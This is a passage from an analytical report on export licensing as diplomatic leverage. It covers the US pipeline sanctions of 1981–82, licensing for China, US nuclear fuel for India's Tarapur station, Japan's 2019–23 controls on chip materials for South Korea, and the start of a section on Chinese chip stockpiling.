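In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law to suppress the Solidarity trade union. Reagan held the Soviet Union largely responsible. On 29 December he extended the licence requirement for oil and gas equipment to cover pipeline and refining equipment, and his government stopped issuing export licences for the Soviet Union.

The measure threatened a Soviet project to pipe gas from western Siberia to western Europe. European banks were financing the pipeline and European companies were supplying most of the equipment, but American pipe-laying machines also mattered, as did the American rotors and blades that European manufacturers used in turbines for pumping the gas.

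Some conservatives wanted a permanent ban. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Trade with Moscow*, published in January 1982, argued for putting trucks and pipeline equipment on a list of goods that the United States would not sell to communist countries. Such a ban would have been simpler to explain than sanctions tied to Poland, but it would have left Reagan with nothing to offer if the Polish government released its prisoners.

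In June 1982 Reagan extended the sanctions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that manufactured under American licence. The sanctions now covered equipment with no American parts, and contracts already signed and licensed.

The allies refused to comply, and OTA gives several reasons. They had committed themselves to the pipeline before the American campaign against it began in earnest. They wanted Siberian gas to reduce their dependence on Middle Eastern oil, and their steel and engineering companies needed the orders. They also pointed out that Reagan had just resumed grain sales, the one product in which America dominated the Soviet market, while asking them to give up the products in which they had more at stake.

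The French government ordered its companies to honour their contracts, and Britain followed. On 26 August Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, shipped three compressors to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department responded by cutting the subsidiary off from American goods and technology, and later imposed similar penalties on companies in Britain, Italy and West Germany.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982 under a settlement with the allies that required nothing of the Soviet Union or Poland. In return, the allies agreed to join in studies of East–West trade and to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas until the studies were finished. The pause on contracts was a small concession, since a weak economy had already reduced demand for gas. The French government denied that it was party to any bargain.

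The sanctions may have delayed the pipeline. American intelligence had some evidence for this, but large Soviet projects usually ran late, and OTA could not separate the effects of the sanctions from those of poor management. The Soviet Union could also have used spare capacity in older pipelines to deliver more gas. Even the strongest supporters of the sanctions did not suggest that they would prevent the pipeline's completion.

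### Effects on Soviet conduct and American exporters

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded in 1983 that nobody had convincingly shown that trade sanctions had ever led the Soviet Union to moderate its policies, and that such a link would be virtually impossible to prove. By then there had been little or no progress in Poland, and dissidents and would-be emigrants were worse off than before. Soviet troops remained in Afghanistan for most of the 1980s.

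OTA thought trade pressure could work only if the United States had a near-monopoly or the other suppliers joined in. For grain and pipeline equipment, it had neither. The inequality in the first section leads to the same conclusion. V, the value of American deliveries, was only what the Soviet Union lost by buying from somebody else, while C, what it would lose by conceding, was control over Afghanistan or Poland. Conceding would therefore have been a bad exchange for the Soviet Union even if it had fully trusted Washington's promises.

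The Soviet economy was also hard to pressure by restricting trade. CIA analysts told Congress in December 1982 that it was performing badly but that its collapse was not "even a remote possibility". They thought it could probably manage without imports better than any other industrial economy. It depended on imports much less than Japan had depended on foreign oil in 1941.

Defenders of the sanctions answered that they had never expected a withdrawal. Carter presented his measures as a sign of disapproval that would deter the next invasion. By that standard the continued occupation of Afghanistan does not count as a failure, but it is hard to see what evidence would. OTA also doubted that the signal was clear. American officials had given such different reasons for the pipeline sanctions that a Soviet leader could not have known from them how to get the sanctions lifted. The reasons were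 to protest about Poland, keep Europe from depending on Soviet gas, hold back the Soviet economy or its earnings of foreign currency, and protest against forced labour.

The losses to American companies are easier to trace. The Commerce Department estimated that the oil and gas controls would cost American exporters $300–600 million over three years, and that the June 1982 extension could have cost their foreign subsidiaries and licensees up to $1.6 billion. Although small relative to the whole economy, these losses were large for the few companies affected.

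Caterpillar, which made pipelaying machines, suffered most visibly. Its share of the Soviet market fell from 85 percent in 1978 to about 15 percent by 1984, according to Multinational Monitor (1987). While Caterpillar waited for licences, its Japanese competitor Komatsu took most of the lost share, having built extra capacity to do so. In March 1983, four months after Reagan lifted the sanctions, Komatsu won a $210 million Soviet order for 500 machines.

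Ingersoll-Rand's experience suggests that companies also gave up business that nobody had forbidden. Insurance covered part of its loss on the truck engine line, but insurers then refused to cover political risks on its other proposed sales to the Soviet Union and East Germany. The government would not guarantee the contracts either, and the company dropped deals worth $60 million.

OTA thought exporters exaggerated these indirect costs but still considered them real, and perhaps more important than the direct ones. They also mattered for linkage, because they reduced the trade that a later administration could threaten to stop. American exports to the Soviet Union fell from $3.6 billion in 1979 to $1.5 billion in 1980, and had recovered only to $2.6 billion by 1982, after the grain embargo ended.

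### Easier licences for China

The same committee controlled exports to China. During the Korean War its members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, a gap known as the China differential. They abolished it in 1957. In the late 1970s the United States began to create a new differential in China's favour.

From 1972, American policy was to treat the Soviet Union and China alike. That began to change in 1978, when Carter's controls on oil equipment applied to the Soviet Union but not to China. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which China strongly condemned, sped up the change. In January 1980 the United States said it would consider selling China some dual-use equipment and non-lethal military supplies, and it soon moved China out of the Soviet category in its export regulations. In 1981 the Reagan administration doubled the technical level of the goods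 it would normally approve for China.

The effect on licences was substantial. OTA lists approvals for secure communications equipment, technology for making transport helicopters and some integrated circuits. In September 1982 the administration licensed a powerful computer of a kind Americans used to simulate missile flights. American exports to China rose from $818 million in 1978 to $2.9 billion in 1982, though warmer relations and China's opening to foreign trade also contributed.

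US officials wanted a "strong, secure and friendly China", but the law required them to refuse exports that would add significantly to a potential enemy's military strength. Commerce Department staff read the new guidelines as a presumption of approval, while the Defense Department was more cautious and went on reviewing about as many applications as before. China's former foreign minister, Huang Hua, complained about the delays and asked whether the United States regarded China as a friend or foe.

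The allies had been wary of treating China differently from the Soviet Union. In 1979 West German officials feared that a new difference in treatment could break up CoCom, and French officials thought it would make a mockery of the security interests CoCom was meant to protect. But the allies also wanted to sell to China. In 1983 the United States moved China into the same export category as many friendly countries, and in 1985 CoCom allowed its members to license a range of goods for China without asking each other first.

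The loosening of export licensing for China is the period's clearest example of licences following diplomatic relations. It was easier than putting pressure on the Soviet Union because the allies wanted to sell more and did not have to be persuaded to give up sales. The policy rested more on shared opposition to the Soviet Union than on any particular Chinese concession, and it weakened when China's own conduct became the issue.

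### Satellite waivers, 1989–99

In June 1989 Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales to China, and plans to further relax CoCom's rules stopped, but China kept the equipment it had already bought.

The measures also stopped American companies from sending satellites to China for launch on Chinese rockets. Congress put this suspension into law in February 1990, but let the President waive it by reporting that China had made progress on political reform or that the waiver was in the national interest. Bush had released three satellites in December 1989, six months after the killings, and one of them, AsiaSat 1, went up on a Chinese rocket in April 1990. Bush and his successor, Bill Clinton, later granted waivers for more launches on grounds of national interest.

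Chinese launches of American satellites suited conditional licensing in some ways. Each satellite needed a new decision, and the satellite did not stay in China after launch. A refusal deprived China of the launch fee and hurt its reputation with foreign customers, and China could not stockpile launches.

The United States did once obtain a promise by withholding licences. In 1991 it imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for supplying missile technology to Pakistan, which blocked licences for satellites and fast computers. It lifted them in March 1992, after China agreed in writing to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that limits missile exports. The promise was specific and did not require China to give up anything as important to it as Afghanistan was to the Soviet Union. It increased China's revenue from satellite launches, but in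 the American view China did not keep it. In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions again over missile equipment for Pakistan.

Launching American satellites from China could leave technical knowledge there that revoking permission for the next launch would not remove. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after take-off. Engineers from Loral and another American company, Hughes, took part in a review of the accident. American investigators later concluded that the companies had passed on, without the required licences, advice that could help China improve its rockets.

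The controversy reduced the President's freedom to adjust licences. In 1996 Clinton had moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which exporters generally found more sympathetic. In October 1998 Congress ordered him to move it back, with effect from 15 March 1999, and to treat the satellites as munitions. Congress also required him to certify, for each satellite bound for China, that the export would not harm the American launch industry or measurably improve China's missile or launch capabilities. In February 1999, before the transfer took effect, the Clinton administration refused to let Hughes export a satellite project worth about $450 million.

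## Reactor fuel for India and the dispute over fuel reserves, 1974–2008

A nuclear reactor can run for decades, but it needs regular supplies of fuel. The United States supplied the reactors and the fuel for the Indian power station at Tarapur. It therefore seemed to have a stronger hold over India than over the Soviet Union, whose trucks and computers kept working after a cut-off. American fuel deliveries ended after 1980. When the two governments agreed to resume nuclear trade in the 2000s, India wanted a fuel reserve that could outlast any future cut-off, but Congress wanted to keep it small.

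### The Tarapur agreement of 1963

In August 1963 the two governments signed an agreement on the station, which was to have two reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts. The reactors needed enriched uranium, which contains more of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does.

In the agreement, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1964), the United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235, not counting what India sent back. In return, India promised not to use any other supplier's fuel there. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a 2012 report to Congress, calls the American guarantee anomalous. Other American nuclear agreements reportedly set the terms for trade without promising any fuel.

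The agreement also limited India's stock of American uranium to the amount needed to load the station fully, plus any extra that both governments thought necessary for continuous operation. India could not build up a larger reserve without American consent.

In return, India accepted safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. But it put on record that it accepted safeguards on the station's equipment because the station would use only American fuel. If the fuel stopped, India could argue that the safeguards on the equipment had lost their basis.

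### How American supply ended

India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974. The United States responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, and Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978.

The Act ended the fuel supply by requiring countries like India to accept "full-scope" safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India could not do this and keep a nuclear weapons programme. The Act also required an end to nuclear exports to such countries if they exploded a device after 10 March 1978, so it did not directly punish India for its 1974 test.

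The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, then refused to approve more fuel for Tarapur. President Carter overrode it by executive order and sent two more shipments. Congress could have blocked him if both chambers had voted to. The House did, but the Senate rejected the resolution by 48 votes to 46. After 1980 the Act stopped all American nuclear exports to India.

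Carter was trying to save one licence for diplomatic reasons in the same year that he suspended hundreds for the Soviet Union. He had much less freedom over Tarapur, because Congress had set a legal condition that good relations could not satisfy. India also learned that an unusually firm American guarantee could be overridden by a law passed 15 years later.

### France, China and Russia take over

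France took over the fuel supply under the terms of the American agreement. This probably suited the United States as well as India, since it kept Tarapur running without giving India a reason to reject the safeguards there.

The arrangement lasted until France adopted the full-scope requirement in 1995, three years after the Nuclear Suppliers Group had done so. China, which had not yet joined the group, then supplied the station. Russia supplied it from 2001 but halted deliveries in December 2004 at the group's insistence. In 2006 Russia agreed to resume them under an exception for safety, reportedly to the dismay of many members.

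In *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, the Indian analyst Brahma Chellaney (2010) writes that the American cut-off left Tarapur "high and dry". He dates the cut-off to the mid-1970s, several years earlier than the Congressional Research Service does, and his description omits the French fuel that followed. It still shows how an Indian critic saw the episode three decades later.

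The cut-off failed to change Indian policy. India never accepted full-scope safeguards, and it tested several nuclear weapons in 1998. Accepting the American condition would have meant giving up its weapons programme, whereas refusing meant little more than changing suppliers, as long as other countries would sell it fuel. The pressure grew as more suppliers adopted the same rule. By the end of 2004 the United States and its partners had closed off most of the alternatives, but within months the United States decided to reopen the trade.

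### Why India wanted a reserve

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan for full civil nuclear cooperation. Bush wanted a broader partnership with India, and Indian officials had made nuclear trade its central issue. Bush promised to seek changes to American law and to the suppliers' rules, and to encourage other countries to consider supplying fuel to Tarapur quickly.

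Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under safeguards. A plan the governments agreed on in March 2006 would place 14 of India's 22 power reactors under safeguards, up from six.

This exposed India to a new risk. Safeguards on the civilian reactors were to be permanent, but a supplier could stop selling fuel at any time. If India opened more reactors to inspection, ran them on imported fuel and then lost its suppliers, it would have to keep allowing inspections without the fuel it had received in return.

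Another American promise could not remove this risk, because the 1963 agreement had already contained one. But fuel already stored in India would remain there even if a later Congress changed the licensing rules. India therefore made support for a fuel reserve one of its conditions for renewed trade. It also wanted access to suppliers in several countries so that it would not depend on the United States alone.

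The size of the reserve greatly affected how easily suppliers could put pressure on India. For a reactor with 30 years left to run, a one-year reserve would give India a year to find another supplier or settle the dispute, while a 30-year reserve would mean it never had to do either. Reactor fuel is consumable, but a buyer with a lifetime's supply is about as hard to pressure as one that holds a durable good.

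### The limit in the Hyde Act

The Hyde Act of December 2006 gave Bush the power to exempt India from the full-scope requirement, but it also set a policy that any fuel reserve for India's safeguarded reactors should be "commensurate with reasonable reactor operating requirements". This wording came from an amendment by then-Senator Barack Obama, which the Senate adopted by voice vote, according to Rediff's *Senate passes amendment to nuke bill* (2006).

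The Act also made it American policy to try to prevent other countries from supplying India if the United States stopped doing so, as France, China and Russia had done after the earlier American cut-off. Together, the two provisions would have kept India vulnerable to a cut-off, with only a modest reserve and no replacement supplier.

Both provisions were less firm than they looked. Congress did not say how many months of fuel were reasonable, and when Bush signed the Act, he declared that he would treat the section containing both provisions as advisory.

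### What the 2007 agreement left open

The two governments finished negotiating their agreement in July 2007. In it, the United States agreed to support an Indian effort to build a strategic fuel reserve to guard against "any disruption of supply over the lifetime of India's reactors" (U.S. Department of State, *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement*, 2007).

"Lifetime" in this phrase can describe either the size of the reserve or the period of protection. India could hold enough fuel to run each reactor until it closed, or it could hold much less and keep refilling the reserve, which would still give some protection for as long as the reactor ran. An earlier paragraph of the same article slightly supports the first reading, because it allows transfers of fuel for operating reactors "for their lifetime", but it does not say that India may receive all that fuel in advance.

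Shyam Saran, a senior Indian diplomat, said in February 2008 that India could build a reserve "to last the lifetime of such reactors". The State Department, however, told Congress in written answers that the two governments had not discussed what "reasonable operating requirements" meant. It expected the size of the reserve to depend on practical matters such as price and storage capacity. A House committee published the answers that September, and *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions* (Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball, 2008) examined them.

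The governments also differed over which interruptions the reserve was meant to cover. The State Department said "disruption" meant an interruption that was not India's fault, such as one caused by a trade war or an American company's failure to deliver. It said the fuel assurances were not meant to protect India from the consequences of another nuclear test. But a spokesperson for India's ruling Congress Party indicated in September 2008 that reserves would keep the reactors running even if other countries ended cooperation over a test.

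The dispute centred on whether the reserve should protect India only from commercial problems or also from a long political embargo. A year or two of fuel would be enough for most commercial problems, but a long embargo would require a very large reserve. Squassoni and colleagues argued that suppliers should not let India accumulate that much fuel, because India could then test a weapon without losing electricity. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to deter testing. For India, though, a reserve it could use only when the United States judged it blameless would not have solved the problem it remembered from Tarapur.

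The agreement and American law also differed on replacement suppliers. The agreement committed the United States, if fuel supplies failed, to meet with India and friendly countries such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. The Hyde Act directed the American government to discourage those same countries from selling fuel to India if the United States had ended its own exports. The State Department reconciled the two by arguing that the American response would depend on who was at fault, but the agreement's text does not draw that distinction.

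The ambiguity probably helped both governments, because a precise figure for the reserve would have given opponents in one country or the other something definite to attack. Singh depended on left-wing parties that opposed the agreement. They withdrew their support in July 2008, and his government narrowly survived a confidence vote. Bush needed approval from Congress, which did not want to support another Indian nuclear test.

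Bush told Congress in September 2008 that the fuel assurances were political commitments and not legally binding. The approval bill (Congressional Record, 2008) repeated the Hyde Act's limit on reserves. It also settled the US interpretation of the agreement by declaring that the agreement had the meaning the administration had given Congress. India had not agreed to this interpretation.

As in 1963, India linked inspections to fuel, but it too left the terms ambiguous. Its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that carries out the inspections, allowed it to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies failed. Anil Kakodkar, who chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, described these only as "unspecified sovereign actions". Some observers feared that India might withdraw reactors from inspection. The IAEA's director general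 replied that the agreement's specific rules on termination would take precedence, and the State Department held that the safeguards were permanent.

### The right of return

The United States also had a legal right to demand back nuclear material and equipment it had already delivered. American law requires nuclear cooperation agreements to include this right of return, which applies if the other country explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards. The right also covers plutonium and other weapons-usable material that the country has produced with the American goods.

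The 2007 agreement allowed either side to make this demand after ending cooperation, and it did not mention nuclear tests. To use the right, the United States would have to:

1. give India written notice that it was terminating the agreement, with its reasons, and hold consultations;
2. stop cooperating, which it could do before the one-year notice period ended if the consultations failed;
3. tell India which items it wanted back, no later than the date of termination;
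4. consult again, giving special consideration to keeping India's reactors running, and agree on the quantities, methods and compensation;
5. make sure, together with India, that the removal and transport would be safe;
6. pay the fair market value of the items and the costs of removing them before they left India.

Indian officials understood the one-year notice period as a cooling-off period. The State Department told Congress that the United States could stop cooperating as soon as it gave notice. The Congressional Research Service also concluded that the United States would keep its right to end cooperation whatever the outcome of the consultations.

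Recovering the goods would take much longer than claiming them, because India would have to agree on the price and the arrangements and then hand the items over. Fresh fuel would be the easiest to return. Used fuel is intensely radioactive, and the Hyde Act made it American policy not to accept any from India's civilian reactors without a special review by Congress. Removing a reactor would mean dismantling a power station. The two governments acknowledged in the agreement that exercising the right would have "profound implications for their relations".

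There is no sign that the United States has ever used a right of return against India. The 1963 agreement contained one, which applied if India broke the safeguards terms and failed to correct the breach, or if the two governments could not agree on the IAEA's role. After 1980 American exports stopped, and the American-built reactors used French fuel. By mid-2012 American companies had still not begun nuclear trade with India under the 2007 agreement, so the United States had little or nothing to reclaim under it.

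The right would not cover fuel from other countries either, unless India had used it in American equipment. A chip supplier with a similar right but no way to disable the chips remotely would also depend on the buyer to return them.

### What India obtained

The agreement took effect on 6 December 2008, nearly three and a half years after Bush and Singh announced their plan. By then the Nuclear Suppliers Group had exempted India from its full-scope requirement. Several members had wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested again, but the final text contained no such condition. The group could impose another collective cut-off only by consensus, although each government could still stop its own sales.

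India quickly arranged to buy fuel from several countries. The French company AREVA agreed in December 2008 to supply 300 tonnes of uranium, and Russian and Kazakh companies signed fuel agreements in the next few months. American companies held back, partly because a 2010 Indian law could make suppliers liable for reactor accidents.

The United States had therefore done most of the diplomatic work to reopen the market but gained little trade that it could later threaten to interrupt. In December 2009 Russia promised to keep supplying fuel even if its nuclear agreement with India ended, a stronger commitment than the United States had been willing to make.

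## Japan's licences for South Korean chip materials, 2019–23

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced stricter export licensing, effective 4 July, for three materials that South Korean chipmakers used. The chipmakers had three days' notice, whereas India had negotiated for years over a fuel reserve to protect it from a cut-off. Japan reversed the change in March 2023, and by that July each country had put the other back on its list of trusted trading partners. The rules were then roughly the same as before the dispute, but Japan's share of the South Korean market had not returned to its earlier level.

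### From bulk to individual licences

Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to clean silicon wafers and strip layers from them. Photoresists are light-sensitive coatings that transfer a circuit pattern onto the wafer. Fluorinated polyimides are strong, heat-resistant plastics, used mainly in flexible displays.

Until July 2019, Japanese exporters could send all three materials to South Korea under bulk licences, each covering many shipments. After that, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019), they needed individual licences for the materials and related technology. They also had to apply to the head office of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) instead of a regional office, and describe the buyer and the product in each application.

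The new requirement covered only grades of the materials on international control lists. For photoresists, that meant those for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. The Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a Japanese export control organisation that defended the measures, estimated in *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019) that less than 1 percent of the trade needed a licence.

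Japan also removed South Korea from its "white list" of trusted destinations. The cabinet approved the change on 2 August and it took effect on 28 August, according to the accounting firm EY (2019). Exporters lost the simplest kind of bulk licence, and they might now need permission even for unlisted goods if there was a risk of military use. But companies with strict internal checks could still get bulk licences for nearly everything except the three materials. In September South Korea's trade ministry acknowledged that the delisting had not tightened controls in practice.

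### Weak controls or retaliation?

METI said that "inappropriate incidents" had occurred and that South Korean officials had not agreed to discuss them. It never disclosed what the incidents were. CISTEC put together some candidates from press reports:

- In 2018 South Korea imported about 36,800 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride from Japan and sent about 4,000 tonnes on to China, to factories owned by South Korean companies. Seoul had licensed these exports, but CISTEC argued that Tokyo's permission was also necessary.
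- South Korea had recorded 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods since 2015, two of them involving hydrogen fluoride.
- South Korean statistics showed 39,650 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride going to Japan, supposedly because it was defective, but Japanese statistics showed only 120 kilograms arriving.

These were fair reasons to ask more questions about hydrogen fluoride, which is also used to make nerve agents. They are not evidence that any of Japan's material reached a weapons programme, and South Korean authorities had detected the 156 cases themselves. None of the three reasons concerned photoresists or polyimides.

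The South Korean government saw the controls as retaliation. In October 2018 the country's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans forced to work for them during the Second World War. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. Japanese officials denied retaliating, as Kageyama and Kim noted at the time, but they still raised the dispute when explaining the controls. Yoshihide Suga, the chief cabinet secretary, cited national security and then complained that talks at a recent summit had produced no "satisfactory solutions" (Associated Press, 2019).

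Shinzo Abe, the prime minister who imposed the controls, later largely confirmed the South Korean view. In a memoir published in 2023, he wrote that Japan had linked the controls to the labour dispute to make South Korea take the dispute more seriously, according to Asia Economy's *Publication of Former Japanese Prime Minister Abe's Memoir*. He still maintained that Japan had only changed a procedure, within the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The controls were an example of tactical linkage, although Japan's official reason for them was export security.

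### What happened to each material

Each month, South Korea bought about $33.6 million of the three materials from Japan and exported about $8.4 billion of chips and display parts, according to *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019). If the supply had stopped, South Korea could have lost about 250 times as much in exports as Japan.

But Japan did approve licences, at very different speeds:

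| Material | Approval time, as of 1 November 2019 | Monthly imports from Japan, 2018 average | August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV photoresist | 30–40 days | $25 million (all photoresists) | $29 million |
| Fluorinated polyimide | About 15 days | Small (broader category) | Little change |
| Hydrogen fluoride, gas | 50–90 days | $5.6 million (gas and liquid) | About zero |
| Hydrogen fluoride, liquid | Still pending | Included above | Included above |

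Of the three materials, only hydrogen fluoride showed a clear and lasting fall in exports to South Korea. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) compared Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of other products and to other countries, from 2017 to May 2021. It found that the controls cut hydrogen fluoride exports by 87.9 percent in value and 97.5 percent in quantity. The hydrogen fluoride still exported therefore cost nearly five times as much per kilogram, perhaps because most of it was of the purest grades. Some Japanese producers redirected sales to countries in the comparison group, which could have exaggerated the estimated fall, but the result held when the main countries were left out.

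They found no such fall for photoresists or polyimides. However, the trade statistics do not separate the restricted grades from the rest, so a short interruption in EUV photoresists might not show up in them.

South Korean chipmakers do not seem to have lost production. In October 2019 the trade ministry said it had no reports of damage, although the government had good reason to publicise any. Demand for memory chips was weak that year and the industry had large unsold stocks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory makers brace for hydrogen fluoride pricing shock*. This helped chipmakers, and the same controls might have done more harm in a boom.

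### Why chipmakers could not simply stock up

Hydrogen fluoride is toxic and corrosive, so a chipmaker cannot store an extra six months' supply in an ordinary warehouse. Storage requires special tanks and costly safety precautions, and the chipmaker may have no spare capacity, according to Wccftech's *Japan Stalls Vital Chemical Exports To South Korean Chipmakers*. The chemical must also stay extremely pure in storage, because minute amounts of other elements can ruin a chip.

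Photoresists deteriorate too, and industry analysts told Goodman and colleagues that the shelf life is three to six months. But most photoresists did not need the new licence, so companies could still buy more of them. South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan jumped to $45 million in July 2019. Its imports of hydrogen fluoride fell below $1 million that month, because companies had only three days' notice and almost no time to bring orders forward.

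South Korean companies therefore had to find other sources of hydrogen fluoride before their stocks ran out. SemiMedia, a trade news site, reported that Samsung expected to need two to three months just to learn whether non-Japanese material would work. Japan took about as long to approve exports of the gas. A company that began testing only after Japan refused a licence could have run out, so it made sense to start testing at once, even if Japan was likely to approve the sale.

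### New suppliers

Taiwan was the quickest to replace Japanese supplies. Its monthly sales of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea rose from $0.4 million in June 2019 to $2.6 million in August, which replaced about two-fifths of what Japan had been sending. Makioka and Zhang also found that imports from the United States nearly quadrupled, but from only about half a million dollars a year. Some of the American material may have been Japanese, since Japan's exports to the United States rose at the same time.

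Over a longer period, most of the replacement supply seems to have come from within South Korea. The table shows South Korea's imports of semiconductor-grade hydrogen fluoride, using Korea International Trade Association figures from ETNews and Asia Economy's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*. The 2019 total and the dollar figures for Japan in 2018 and 2021 are calculated from the reported shares.

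| Period | Total imports | From Japan | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $159.5 million | $66.8 million | 41.9% |
| 2019 | $112.8 million | $36.3 million | 32.2% |
| 2020 | $72.9 million | $9.4 million | 12.9% |
| January–November 2021 | $82.0 million | $11.2 million | 13.6% |

Total imports from other countries also fell, from about $93 million in 2018 to $64 million in 2020, so they cannot have made up for the fall in imports from Japan. Lower prices may explain part of this, but South Korean companies were also making more of the material. In August 2019 the government promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to develop domestic production of 100 strategic products. In January 2020 it announced that a local company could mass-produce high-purity hydrogen fluoride, and by September 2020 Samsung was using domestic material in part of its manufacturing.

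Some of the new suppliers were Japanese companies producing outside Japan. JSR, a photoresist maker, supplied Samsung from a joint venture in Belgium. Four Japanese materials companies that Makioka and Zhang examined expanded their South Korean subsidiaries, while sales by the parent companies in Japan fell by an average of 7.9 percent in 2020. The sample is very small and the pandemic had begun, so this evidence is only suggestive.

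Morita Chemical, a Japanese hydrogen fluoride maker, suffered the clearest loss. South Korea bought more than 90 percent of its exports, and its annual profit fell by 90 percent. The company received export approval only on 24 December 2019, nearly six months after the controls began, as Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports* reported.

### How the controls ended

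South Korea complained to the WTO on 11 September 2019 about Japan's licensing of the three materials, but not about its own removal from Japan's white list. A week later it removed Japan from its own white list. In August it had also decided to end an agreement with Japan on sharing military intelligence, though it never let the agreement lapse completely.

Relations improved briefly that winter. On 16 December export control officials from the two countries held their first formal dialogue since the measures began. Four days later METI allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales, and Morita's approval followed that week. But the main dispute continued. South Korea had paused its WTO case during the talks and resumed it in June 2020, and on 29 July the WTO established a panel to hear it.

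The dispute eased after Yoon Suk Yeol replaced Moon Jae-in as South Korea's president in 2022. On 6 March 2023 Yoon's government announced that a third party would compensate the wartime workers, so the Japanese companies would not have to pay. It suspended the WTO case the same day, and the two governments agreed to discuss export controls. Those talks ended on 16 March, when Yoon met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo and Japan announced that it would lift the controls. South Korea would withdraw its WTO complaint in return, according to *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023).

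Japan returned the three materials to bulk licensing on 23 March 2023. South Korea restored Japan to its trusted list in April, and Japan restored South Korea to its own list on 21 July, under METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade* (2023).

South Korea did make a concession on wartime labour, but more likely because Yoon wanted better relations with Japan than because Abe's linkage worked. In the terms of the inequality in the first section, Yoon put a lower cost, C, on the concession. Moon's government had refused one for almost three years, including the months when the controls hurt most. By 2023 South Korean companies had replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride, so the value to them of regaining easy access, V, had fallen. The controls gave Japan something to offer Yoon in return, but there is little sign that they forced the change.

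### Trade after the controls

Japan supplied about 10 percent of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports from 2020 to 2022. Its share rose above 20 percent in 2023, about half its 2018 level, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult*. A Morita official did not expect sales to South Korea to recover fully and hoped to sell more to the United States.

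Japan kept around 90 percent of the polyimide market. Its share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell from 93.2 percent in 2018 to 65.4 percent in 2024 (SemiMedia, 2025), even though the controls had barely reduced that trade. Production in Belgium explains some of the decline, and Japan's JSR shares in the profits from that production. Buyers may also have wanted a second source in case Japan used its licences again.

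South Korea did not become self-sufficient either. Its hydrogen fluoride makers reduced their exposure to Japan's licences, but they still buy raw material from China and purify it, much as Japanese companies did for them before 2019. In May 2026 they were paying about 40 percent more for that raw material than at the start of the year, according to TrendForce's *Anhydrous Hydrogen Fluoride Supply Tightens, Raising Concerns Across Semiconductor Materials Chain* (2026).

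### Why the rules could go full circle

Both countries were allies of the United States, and Japan was not trying to hold back South Korean chipmaking, so Japan could ease the controls without strengthening an enemy. American officials could not say the same about easing controls on computers for the Soviet Union. Japan's controls had also slowed trade without ending it. Most photoresists and polyimides were still being shipped, and companies on both sides still had customers and suppliers to return to.

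Japan's official reason for the measures was that South Korea's export controls were weak, so it could lift them by finding that those controls had improved. In its *Call for Public Comments on the Bill for the Cabinet Order* (2023), METI announced that South Korea's export controls were now as effective as Japan's. This meant neither government had to describe the change as something given in return for the labour settlement.

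Neither country needed a new law, unlike the United States when it reopened nuclear trade with India. Japan had imposed the licence requirement by amending its guidelines and removed it the same way, through METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice on the Operation* (2023), one week after the announcement. Changing the white list took longer because it required a cabinet order and a public consultation. Removing South Korea took about eight weeks in 2019, and restoring it took twelve in 2023.

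## Chinese purchases ahead of US chip controls, 2019–25

Between 2019 and 2025, Chinese companies bought chips and chip parts on a large scale ahead of American controls. They bought phone and network chips first, then parts for AI chips, and finally finished AI chips from Nvidia. They often had months of warning, and chips are small and keep for years. South Korean chipmakers, by contrast, had three days' notice of Japan's controls and could not easily store hydrogen fluoride.

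### A year between Huawei's listing and the cut-off

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, began stockpiling chips before BIS blacklisted it, having seen American sanctions hit its Chinese rival ZTE in 2018. According to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, Huawei bought more chips than usual in the second half of that year and reportedly built up three to twelve months' supply.

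BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, with a presumption of denial for licence applications. The next day the head of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit, told staff that the company's reserves would last at least a year, Yicai Global reported.

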